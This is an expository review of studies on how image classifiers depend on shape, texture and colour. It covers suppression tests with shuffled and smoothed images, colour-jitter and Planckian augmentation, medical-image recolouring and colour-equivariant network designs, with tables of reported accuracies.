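To find out how much the cuts matter, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from the shuffled image over the unshuffled one. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone reduced the relative accuracy of a ResNet-50 with basic training to 0.54, while shuffling reduced it to 0.07. They correctly concluded that the cuts can't explain the whole effect, but the lines alone accounted for about half of this network's loss. ConvNeXtV2, a much newer convolutional network, had a relative accuracy of 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with shuffling.

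### What people and networks lost

The table shows relative accuracy for people and for six of the twelve networks in the study. MobileNetV3 is a small convolutional network for phones, and DeiT is a vision transformer. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer trained on images and their captions.

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
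| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 |
| DeiT | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed from the images and nearly three quarters when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test had made this reliance look like a preference for texture.

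The human results make me-too conclusions about the networks harder than they seem.

People also lost the most without local shape. They lost 24% from the 6×6 shuffle and only 2% from the bilateral filter, which again suggests that shuffling was the harsher treatment. The ResNet-50 lost about three times as much as people did from shuffling and about ten times as much from smoothing. Although its raw loss was larger from shuffling, the comparison with people suggests that this network depends unusually heavily on texture. The tenfold ratio is unstable, however, because people lost so little from smoothing.

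The rule for counting answers also affects the results. People picked the category that seemed most likely, but a network shown a cat got no credit if it gave "cat" 45% and every other category less. When Burgert and colleagues instead counted the network's most probable category as its answer, the figure for local shape rose from 0.276 to 0.361 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.647 to 0.748 for ConvNeXtV2. That puts ConvNeXtV2 about as close to people as CLIP ViT is in the table. The claim that training on captions brings a model closest to human vision therefore needs a comparison under the same rule, but Burgert and colleagues give the alternative figures for only three models, and CLIP isn't one of them.

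Burgert and colleagues also used easy photographs, mostly those on which a ResNet-50 was most confident. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative accuracy averaged only 0.62 without texture and 0.24 without local shape. Telling two breeds of dog apart takes much more fine detail than telling a cat from a truck. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebra, stone wall and spider's web, which have distinctive repeating patterns.

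Modern training more than doubled the ResNet-50's score for local shape without changing its architecture. One possible reason is CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and so gets a network used to straight cuts through objects. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, the eight networks trained with CutMix all kept at least 0.44 after the 6×6 shuffle, and the four trained without it kept at most 0.42. This is only weak evidence, because the networks differ in many other ways. Burgert and colleagues also warn that such augmentations resemble the shuffling and may inflate pretrained models' scores.

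They also admit that shape, texture and colour depend on one another, so no filter can isolate one completely. Each treatment weakens its cue without removing it, and smoothing, like shuffling, can introduce artefacts. They add that the human results come from very brief glimpses and a short list of categories, which is not how people normally look at things.

### Medical and satellite images

Networks trained on other kinds of image rely on other cues. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. Because these have different numbers of classes, they corrected for guessing:

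relative accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance).

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy by far the most. The medical networks lost a lot of accuracy in greyscale on most datasets, though not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. The loss makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. Smoothing substantially reduced accuracy on all five satellite and aerial datasets, and greyscale reduced it noticeably. Classes such as farmland and housing are closer to patterns than to objects with an outline.

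Part of the difference between fields may come from training. The networks for everyday photographs had first trained on ImageNet, while the others had started from scratch. When the satellite networks also started from ImageNet, their performance losses from smoothing and greyscale shrank by up to 20%, but the overall pattern remained. Anyone who fits a model to an unusual kind of image should therefore run the suppression test on that model rather than rely on results for everyday photographs.

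### Other filters give a different order

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that losses from different filters are not comparable until the tester knows how much useful information each filter destroys. They show that moving an image five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape scores, although the object is as recognisable as before. Their alternative, the Semantic Degradation Index, works as follows:

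1. Describe each original image by a long list of hand-designed measurements of its patterns at several scales.
2. Find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Compute J, the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them.
4. Compute J again for the altered images, using the same combinations.

The index is then

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original.

If J falls from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to remove texture and replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

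The new filters probably explain more of this reversal than the index does. At one fixed setting, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept only 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after distortion. Distortion and the 6×6 shuffle left similar edge-similarity scores (0.22 and 0.21), yet the ResNet-50 in Burgert and colleagues' study kept only 28% of its accuracy after shuffling. Distortion leaves each part next to its neighbours, so it may preserve much more shape than a pixel-by-pixel score can measure. Blurring weakens contours as well as texture.

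The index may partly reflect how unfamiliar the altered images are. Jiang and colleagues reduce the measurements to at most 512 components, then find up to 15 combinations of these that best separate the categories. They do both on the same 800 images whose separation they then measure. Such a close fit will worsen when the images change in almost any way.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) ran a third suppression test in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. They also found that an older convolutional network, ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, relied more on texture than on shape. To remove texture, they let colours spread along edges but hardly across them, in 16,384 small steps. To remove shape, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same image. ResNet-101's accuracy was 0.989 on the originals, 0.326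 without texture and 0.848 without shape.

The 32 cells are about the same size as the 36 squares of a 6×6 shuffle, so piece size can't explain why this network did so much better. The difference may arise because random pieces can repeat a telling part, such as a cat's face, or because the cells have no regular grid of cuts. The networks also differed in depth and training, which may have contributed. Whether shape or texture ranks higher clearly depends on the filters used to remove them, so testers should name the filters when they report the ranking.

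Comparing models under the same filter is safer. In Jiang and colleagues' results at the fixed setting, the five convolutional networks kept an average of 68% of their accuracy after blurring, and the five transformers kept 84%. Under distortion, the averages were 72% and 84%. Heinert and colleagues likewise found that a large ConvNeXt kept far more accuracy without texture than ResNet-101 did (0.838 compared with 0.326), and that it also did better without shape.

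Researchers can also measure reliance without separating shape from texture. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to one scale of detail at a time and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. The 14 people in the study were sensitive to noise in a single band one octave wide, in which the finest detail is twice as fine as the coarsest. The bands for the 76 networks were two to four octaves wide. Noise in detail that people don't use can therefore make a network fail on a picture that people can still recognise. The images were greyscale and low in contrast, so the exact widths may not apply to ordinary colour photographs.

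### Is texture bias built into convolutional networks?

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, slides for a position paper at the ICML conference, Kayyam (2026) argues that the architecture of convolutional networks biases them towards fine detail over overall shape. Convolutional filters respond to small regions, and pooling merges neighbouring responses, which discards the exact positions that define an overall shape. Kayyam argues that more data and augmentation can change a network's answers but not this mechanism, so the bias returns when conditions change. The proposed remedy is new architectures, for example with feedback connections.

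The supporting experiment uses images, 28 pixels wide, of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots. Either shape or texture is enough to solve the training task. Size and position vary at random, so they can't serve as shortcuts. The networks were trained without augmentation, ten times in each condition. All of them were nearly perfect when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the predictions followed the texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

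This shows which cue the networks rely on when either would work, but it is weak evidence that convolution causes the preference. The comparison included a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutional filters or pooling, and it also did better with texture alone. In the texture-only test, the pattern filled the entire image, so the networks saw more of it than they had in training. Kayyam criticises a similar flaw in the cue-conflict images, as do Burgert and colleagues. Kayyam also tried a convolutional network with sparse activity, which used shape more on the squares and circles but did not improve on textured digits or clothing, where an architectural remedy should also work.

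Much of the dispute is over what counts as "shape". *Position*, the paper behind the slides, defines true shape in its abstract as only the stable relations between an object's parts, so a network that uses fragments of contour doesn't qualify. Burgert and colleagues call the same fragments local shape. Both descriptions fit a ResNet-50 that depends heavily on what lies within each small region of an image and little on the overall arrangement. It keeps 83% of its accuracy when the image is cut into nine large squares and shuffled, and 28% when it is cut into 36 small ones.

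Studies disagree about whether networks lose more performance without texture or without shape, largely because of the filters used to remove them. Kayyam also disagrees with Burgert and colleagues about whether training can change what a convolutional network relies on. The ResNet-50 with modern training is evidence that it can, but only up to a point. Its improvement from 0.276 to 0.618 doesn't show that it has learned overall shape, because a network that still performs well after shuffling depends less on how the parts are arranged.

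The letter experiment by Hermann and colleagues is more direct evidence against Kayyam's claim, because the convolutional networks in it did learn overall shape. Hermann and colleagues also found that replacing convolution with self-attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine distant patches, did not substantially change the preference for texture.

Architecture still has some influence. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) kept a network's convolutional filters unchanged, spaced out the points that its pooling layers compare, and retrained only the final classification layer. This improved accuracy on drawings and other images with little texture. They too regard texture bias as inherent to convolution, but their result shows that a modest change can shift it without a new kind of network.

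### Missing colour and wrong colour

A greyscale copy takes colour away, while a wrong colour supplies false evidence. Suppose a network has to decide between a lemon and a lime. The outline adds 1 to the log-odds of "lemon", and a yellow skin adds 2. The probability of "lemon" is then

1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.95.

In greyscale, only the outline contributes to the score, and the probability drops to 0.73. If the lemon is dyed green, its colour subtracts 2 from the score, which brings the total to −1 and the probability to 0.27. The network passes the greyscale test and fails the wrong-colour test, although it relies on colour to the same degree in both.

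Greyscale isn't perfectly neutral either, because the network still receives three equal colour values, which make grey, a typical colour for elephants and knives. A greyscale copy also differs from an infrared picture, in which a dark jacket can come out light, but it is a closer test for a camera at night than a picture with wrong colours. Wrong-colour tests are closer to a white-balance error or a repainted van. The white-balance errors that Afifi and Brown imitated lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 11 points. These were mild examples of wrong colour, because they tinted the whole picture rather than giving objects impossible colours.

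### Greyscale tests

Early results suggested that colour was unimportant. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen et al., 2017) tested three people and three networks of the time (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) on colour and greyscale photographs from the 16 categories. Accuracy in greyscale fell by 1.88% on average for the people and 4.81% for the networks. Only the networks' drops were statistically significant, but with three people, one of them an author, the study could easily have missed a small human drop.

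Newer networks give similar figures on the same categories. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of ten models, greyscale reduced each model's performance less than blur or distortion did. ResNet-50 kept 88% of its performance, the five convolutional networks 91% on average, and the transformers 96%. But these categories are broad, and almost all of them, like trucks and chairs, lack a characteristic colour.

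Removing colour has especially little effect on face recognition. In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) scored the similarity of pairs of faces in colour and again in greyscale, with a matcher trained on colour photographs. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.97, and the correlation for a commercial product was about 0.96. The pattern was the same for Black and white men and women.

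Bhatta and colleagues also trained matchers from scratch on greyscale faces and tested them on mostly colour ones. ResNet-18, a small network, was less accurate than the same network trained on colour images, but ResNet-101 was just as accurate. They got the same result after removing the 6–8% of photographs in the original training sets that were already grey, so those photographs probably hadn't taught the matchers to ignore colour. A likelier explanation is that a person's skin colour varies so much between photographs that it is little help in identifying them.

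### Switched channels, rotated hues and negatives

Colour matters far more when the classes differ in colour. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, adapted a psychology experiment in which people name objects fastest in their natural colours, more slowly in greyscale and slowest in the wrong colours. They trained networks on normal images and tested them on normal images, greyscale copies and copies with switched colour channels. The switch moves the green values to the red channel, the blue values to the green channel and the red values to the blue channel, so a red strawberry turns blue. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for ResNet-18, trained from scratch and averaged over several runs.

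| Dataset | Original | Greyscale | Switched channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 everyday classes) | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds) | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| Oxford Flowers (102 kinds) | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 |

The network trained on flowers lost more than four fifths of its accuracy in greyscale, while the one trained on everyday objects in STL-10 lost less than a tenth. Singh and colleagues found similar patterns in other architectures and concluded that dependence on colour comes more from the dataset than from the network. The dependence was greater on datasets with more classes, but they did not separate the effect of the number of classes from that of how informative the colours are. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the loss, and the flower network then scored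 64.8% in greyscale, compared with 97.4% on the original images. These networks are small and old, so the contrast between datasets is more useful than the figures themselves, which don't indicate how well a current model would do.

Every network in the table did worse with switched channels than in greyscale, as expected from the lemon example. But switched images also differ more from the originals. On STL-10, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, was 0.10 between the colour values of switched and original images, and 0.06 between those of greyscale and original images. The networks may therefore have done worse on switched images partly because those images were less familiar. A tester could check this by looking at the wrong answers. If a network labels a bluish robin as a blue jay, the wrong colour caused the error, whereas errors spread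 across unrelated birds are probably due to the images being unfamiliar.

Switching the channels in this way is the same as rotating the hue by a third of the colour circle. A general hue rotation adds an angle θ to every pixel's hue,

h′ = (h + θ) mod 360°,

and leaves saturation alone. Testers can raise θ step by step and find the point at which accuracy starts to fall, which a single channel switch can't reveal. Rotation is not a perfectly pure colour shift, because the eye and the usual greyscale formula give green about five times as much weight as blue. A red berry among green leaves becomes a blue berry among red leaves, and the brightness contrast between the two changes along with the colour. The tester should measure that change or correct for it.

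A photographic negative replaces each pixel value v with 255 − v, so shadows become bright and highlights dark. Singh and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.3 between negatives and originals on STL-10, three times the divergence for switched colour channels, so they preferred switching channels. A network may fail on negatives because they reverse the normal shading of surfaces rather than because they change the colours.

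Singh and colleagues also found that a network can learn to cope with wrong colours and still need colour. They took a bird classifier pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on images with randomly switched channels and other colour changes, and finished on normal images. Its accuracy with switched channels rose from 17.6% to 69.9%, close to the 71.5% it reached on the original images, but its accuracy in greyscale rose only from 31.0% to 45.4%. Testing it only with switched channels would have made it look robust to colour changes, because it had trained on them. The training also lowered accuracy on the original images from 77.4% to 71.5%.

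## Training with altered colours

Singh and colleagues' results with a bird classifier suggest that a network learns to tolerate mainly the colour changes used in training. Anyone using colour augmentation therefore has to choose which changes to make and how large to make them. Too little augmentation leaves the network dependent on colour, while too much can leave it unable to distinguish classes that differ mainly in colour.

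### What each method does to a pixel

A pixel in a photograph of a strawberry might have red, green and blue values of 220, 40 and 40, on a scale from 0 to 255.

Colour jitter changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of a training image by random amounts. Changing the brightness multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, so a factor of 0.8 turns (220, 40, 40) into (176, 32, 32). Changing the contrast moves every pixel towards or away from the average grey of the image. If that average is 120, halving the contrast turns the original pixel into (170, 80, 80). Changing the saturation moves each pixel towards or away from its own shade of grey.

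Hue jitter moves the pixel around the colour circle. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat the three values as a point in space and rotate it by an angle θ about the line on which red, green and blue are equal:

R′ = pR + qG + rB
G′ = rR + pG + qB
B′ = qR + rG + pB,

where p = (1 + 2 cos θ)/3, q = (1 − cos θ)/3 − sin θ/√3 and r = (1 − cos θ)/3 + sin θ/√3. At 120°, p and q are 0 and r is 1, so each value simply moves to the next channel. The pixel becomes (40, 220, 40), and the strawberry is green.

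At 60°, p and r are 2/3 and q is −1/3, which gives (160, 160, −20). The image can't store a negative value, so the program replaces −20 with 0. Rotating the result back by 60° then gives (213, 53, 53) instead of the original (220, 40, 40). Many image libraries avoid this by adding the angle to the hue directly, which turns the pixel into (220, 220, 40). The two methods agree only at multiples of 120°, so "a hue shift of 60°" can produce different colours in different papers.

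Random greyscale converts a random share of the training images to grey. The usual formula is

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.

For the strawberry pixel, Y is 65.8 + 23.5 + 4.6 = 94, so the pixel becomes (94, 94, 94). The green version of the same pixel would become (146, 146, 146), because rotating the hue also changes brightness.

Channel shuffling puts the red, green and blue values in one of six possible orders, chosen at random. Three of the orders rotate the hue by 0°, 120° or 240°, and the other three also reverse the order of the colours around the hue circle. Shuffling can turn a red strawberry green or blue but never orange, so it trains a network on a few large colour changes but no small ones.

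Planckian jitter allows only colour changes that a plausible light source could cause. In *Planckian Jitter* (2022), Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues draw a random temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin and use Planck's law to calculate the light that an ideal glowing body would give off at that temperature. This light is orange at low temperatures and bluish at high ones. They convert it to red, green and blue factors, multiply the image's channels by them, and then adjust brightness and contrast. If a warm lamp multiplies the three channels by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.7, the strawberry pixel becomes (242, 40, 28), which is still red.

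This leaves out some real lamps, such as greenish fluorescent tubes. Multiplication is also only an approximation for finished camera images, because of the nonlinear adjustments Afifi and Brown described.

Colorist, a method for medical images, copies the colour statistics of another picture. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each colour channel in both pictures and change every value x to

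x′ = (x − μ_content) · σ_style / σ_content + μ_style.

Suppose the strawberry picture has channel means of 120, 100 and 100, and the other picture has means of 150, 90 and 130 and standard deviations half as large. The red value becomes (220 − 120)/2 + 150 = 200, and the whole pixel becomes (200, 60, 100). The pixels don't move, so outlines stay in place. But a channel's mean depends on the picture's contents as well as the light. This matters little for tissue slides, which all have similar contents, but a street scene could take on a green tint because the other picture was of a lawn.

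### Early results on shape bias

In 2020, Hermann and colleagues tested how ordinary augmentations affect the cue-conflict score. Random cropping, which nearly everyone used, lowered the shape bias. The standard version cuts out a random rectangle covering as little as 8% of the image and enlarges it, so the network often gets a patch of an animal's fur without the animal's outline. A ResNet-50 trained on random crops had a shape bias of 19.5%, compared with 28.4% for one trained on the centre of each image. However, training on centre crops lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

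Colour distortion, blur and noise all raised the shape bias, while rotating the images by quarter turns made almost no difference. Hermann and colleagues then combined the useful changes. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the row above, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
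| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

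Colour distortion accounted for two thirds of the total gain on sketches and did not lower ImageNet accuracy. Sketches usually have no colour, though, so the network may have improved on them because it relied less on colour, not because it recognised shapes better. The last two steps raised the shape bias by 13.5 points but did not improve results on sketches, and they lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points, so shape bias alone was a poor guide to when to stop.

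These results come from one older architecture and rely on a score with the faults that Kim and colleagues later described. They still show that colour augmentation affects more than the model's response to colour.

### What hue jitter gains and costs

Lengyel and colleagues trained small ResNets with and without colour jitter on eight datasets. They tested the networks on the original images and on copies with hues rotated by angles from −180° to 180°. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the datasets, with the hue-shifted figures averaged over all angles.

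| Dataset | Original, no jitter | Original, jitter | Hue-shifted, no jitter | Hue-shifted, jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 13.4 | 68.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 69.9 | 72.7 | 37.6 | 72.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5 | 80.6 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 51.1 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 69.2 | 47.0 | 69.1 |
| ImageNet | 69.7 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 67.1 |

Training with colour jitter removed nearly all the loss of accuracy caused by rotated hues. On the original images, it raised accuracy on five of the eight datasets, including flowers, and lowered it by at most about two points on the others. It may have helped because some of these training sets are small, and a network can easily memorise the colours of a few examples.

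Augmentation has to vary hue to make a model robust to hue shifts. Lengyel and colleagues also tried AugMix, a general method that blends several altered copies of each image. It raised accuracy on the original flowers to 75.5%, well above the result with jitter, but accuracy on the hue-shifted flowers was only 16.0%.

Colour jitter is much more harmful when colour is part of the label. Lengyel and colleagues made a set of handwritten digits in red, green and blue, with a separate class for each combination, such as "red 3" and "green 3". Some combinations were rare in training. An ordinary network reached 71.6% accuracy and a greyscale one 24.2%. A network designed to ignore large changes of hue reached 29.4%, and networks trained with jitter did no better.

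If colour jitter turns a red 3 green as often as it leaves it red, the training set contains identical images with different colour labels. The network then minimises its loss by giving each of the three colours a probability of 1/3, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, on every image. Even if it recognises every digit, it will predict the colour correctly only a third of the time.

Real datasets usually mix classes that need colour with classes that don't, so the harm from colour jitter is easy to miss. Suppose jitter adds 2 points of accuracy to 95 classes and takes 40 points from the other five. Average accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. An engineer who looks only at the average would conclude that jitter had almost no effect, although five classes had become unreliable. Checking the accuracy of each class is especially important if one of them is a ripe fruit or a warning light.

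### Jitter in training without labels

Training with altered colours can do more harm to an encoder that learns without labels. Such training often gives a network two altered copies of the same picture and adjusts it until both produce nearly the same vector. If the copies differ in colour, the easiest way to make the vectors match is to leave colour out of them. If the encoder does this, a classifier added later can't use colour.

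Zini and colleagues trained encoders in this way on small CIFAR-100 images and then fitted a linear classifier to the vectors. With the default colour changes (jitter and random greyscale), accuracy was 59.9% on CIFAR-100 and 30.0% on flowers. Without colour changes, it was 41.9% and 36.5%. These changes therefore helped a lot on everyday objects but hurt on flowers. The gain on CIFAR-100 depended on random greyscale, since accuracy fell to 42.0% when they kept the jitter but removed the greyscale. Planckian jitter gave 47.3% on CIFAR-100 and 42.8% on flowers.

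These images were only 32 pixels wide, which leaves little besides colour to distinguish one flower from another. Zini and colleagues repeated the experiment with encoders trained on ImageNet at 224 pixels, and the results were much less clear. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are for pairs of encoders whose vectors were joined end to end.

| Test data | Default jitter | Planckian jitter | Default + Planckian | Default + default |
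|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 54.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 | 56.2 |
| Fruit and vegetables (VegFru) | 67.6 | 65.8 | 74.7 | 70.6 |
| Textures (T1K+) | 71.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 73.5 |
| Flowers (Flowers-102) | 93.2 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 93.1 |

With larger images, the default jitter did better than Planckian jitter on flowers. Zini and colleagues suggest that these images show enough shape and texture for colour to add little. The default jitter also did better on fruit and vegetables, where one would expect colour to matter. So it does much less harm to a modern encoder that receives detailed pictures than it did in the experiment with small images.

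Joining the two kinds of encoder worked best on every dataset. The last column shows that the improvement did not come only from having twice as many numbers, which suggests that the Planckian encoder supplied some useful colour information that the default encoder had lost. Joining them requires training and running two networks.

Planckian jitter had a clearer advantage under changed light. When Zini and colleagues tinted the test images to imitate different light sources, the encoder trained with Planckian jitter hardly changed in accuracy between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin, while the one trained with default jitter became less accurate as the light moved away from white. Default jitter includes far larger colour changes than these tints, so training on a wide range of hues doesn't guarantee robustness to a modest tint. However, the test favoured Planckian jitter because its training images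 were tinted to imitate the same kind of light.

### Matching colours in medical images

Two hospitals can stain the same tissue in slightly different shades, and their scanners can add further differences. These differences can seriously affect medical models, which can rely heavily on colour. Doerrich and colleagues tested Colorist on several such shifts. During training, Colorist recoloured 30% of the images to match another image from the training set. The table gives balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies), averaged over three training runs.

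| Test | No augmentation | Colour jitter | Greyscale | Colorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Tissue with a different stain | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Blood cells, new microscope | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Trained on bone marrow, tested on blood | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Retinas, new camera | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Average of all eight tests | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

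Colorist had the highest average of the 17 methods in the study, but its lead over plain colour jitter came mostly from the test with a different stain. Without that test, the lead shrank from three points to about one. Jitter was slightly better on tissue from a new hospital and clearly better on blood cells.

The result with the different stain is also hard to explain. Colorist took its colours only from the training images, which all had the usual pink and purple stain. The test images had a different stain, so recolouring could not have shown the network the new colours. It may have helped by making the exact shade less reliable as a cue. If so, a stronger or differently tuned jitter might do the same, but Doerrich and colleagues used default settings for the methods they compared with Colorist.

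In blood cell classification, greyscale augmentation scored a balanced accuracy of 0.10, far worse than no augmentation and close to the 0.08 expected from guessing among 13 classes. Greyscale did help when the network trained on bone marrow and was tested on blood, so the type of tissue alone doesn't determine whether removing colour helps.

Colorist needs no training of its own and can't add or erase cells, as an image-generating model might. But Doerrich and colleagues note that it can't correct for differences in resolution, anatomy or how the image was taken.

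### Greyscale first and colour later

Newborn babies see colour poorly, and some researchers have trained networks in a similar order, with greyscale images first and colour images later. The idea is that the network forms its early filters from brightness alone, and colour can then add to what it has learned instead of replacing it.

*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* describes an experiment in which a network trained first on greyscale images and then on colour ones performed better when colour was later removed or changed. Its filters also responded more to brightness.

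Training on greyscale images first and colour images later differs from random greyscale, which mixes the two throughout training, and from training on greyscale alone. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* compared networks trained on colour images with networks trained on greyscale ones, each with three schedules of blur. The researchers expected the greyscale networks to have a stronger shape bias, because many everyday categories can't be identified by colour. But a network trained only on greyscale can't learn to use colour, as one that finishes on colour images can.

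Testing whether the order matters would require comparing greyscale-first training with training on the same numbers of grey and coloured images in random order. If the two networks did equally well, the benefit would come from the grey images rather than their order, and random greyscale would be the simpler method. The developmental visual diet extends this idea by also changing sharpness and contrast.

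### Networks built to handle rotated hues

A network's structure can do part of the work of augmentation. In the colour-equivariant network that Lengyel and colleagues designed, rotating the hue of the input shifts the network's internal responses in a predictable way. In symbols,

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x),

where x is the image, Φ is a layer of the network, T rotates the hue and T′ rearranges the layer's output. If T′ changes nothing at all, the layer is invariant, which means that its output is the same for every hue. The network works as follows:

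1. The first layer makes three copies of each filter, with their colours rotated by 0°, 120° and 240°. If a red strawberry activates the first copy, the same strawberry in green activates the second copy by the same amount.
2. Later layers keep the three sets of responses separate but use the same weights for all of them, so what the network learns about red strawberries also applies to green ones.
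3. Before the final classification, a pooling step combines the three sets, for example by keeping the largest response.

Sharing weights helped most when some colours were rare. On the coloured digits, the weight-sharing network reached 91.4% accuracy without the pooling step and 29.4% with it, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary network. Without pooling, the weight-sharing network still had access to colour, so it could tell a red 3 from a green one.

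The pooling step also makes the network robust to hue shifts. When Lengyel and colleagues removed it from a network for classifying flowers, the network became as sensitive to rotated hues as an ordinary ResNet. But a network with pooling loses some colour information, so it can't separate classes whose hues are 120° apart.

Even with pooling, three rotations cover only part of the colour circle. On hue-shifted flowers, the network's accuracy peaked at −120°, 0° and 120° and averaged 33.3%, compared with 13.4% for an ordinary network. Adding jitter raised the average to 73.9%, about five points more than an ordinary network with jitter. The extra points may come from colour differences within the picture, such as the contrast between petals and leaves, which a rotation partly preserves. They can't come from learning that a particular petal is purple, because accuracy was about the same at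 every rotation.

The gain is smaller on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-18 with jitter scored 69.4% on the original images and 67.1% on the hue-shifted ones. The equivariant version that did best on hue-shifted images, in which only the first stage is equivariant, scored 69.4% and 68.9%. It needs about 60% more computation than the ordinary network, and a fully equivariant one needs nearly three times as much. Given this extra computation, jitter is the better choice for most purposes.

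In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) object that rotations other than multiples of 120° produce impossible colours, such as a blue value of −20, and that clipping these values breaks the equivariance. Their network changes the hue of the input image and leaves the filters alone. With four rotations, this reduced the equivariance error more than a thousandfold. Lengyel and colleagues had considered the problem minor in practice, and the older design with four rotations did misclassify only 0.6% of hue-shifted images in a simple test with coloured 3D shapes.

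Yang and colleagues also built versions that handle changes in saturation. On tissue from a new hospital, one of these misclassified 16.1% of images, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They did not test a network trained with jitter on this dataset, but Doerrich and colleagues did, and theirs reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94. The two studies used different networks and different sets of training hospitals, but the comparison gives little reason to choose the special architecture over jitter for this problem.

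On ordinary photographs, the results depend on the dataset. Yang and colleagues' network with four hue rotations had the lowest error on cars (20.4%, compared with 22.4% for a ResNet with jitter) and on pets (27.4%, compared with 30.1%). On CIFAR-100, its error was 34.7%, higher than a plain ResNet's 32.0%.

### Changing the colours of only one class

Augmentation can create a new shortcut if it treats the classes differently. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) studied networks that decide whether a photograph of a skin lesion shows a melanoma. These networks may use the colour of the surrounding skin, which carries no information about the lesion. Their method estimates where the lesion is, keeps those pixels, and replaces the skin around them with a synthetic texture in one of six skin tones.

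Altering the colours of the training images equally for both classes made the network depend less on the skin around a lesion. Changing only the tone of that skin reversed the network's decision in 5.4% of cases, compared with 19.8% for a network trained on unaltered images. Over five training runs, replacing the background of the test images lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for the network trained on altered images and by 8.2 points for the other.

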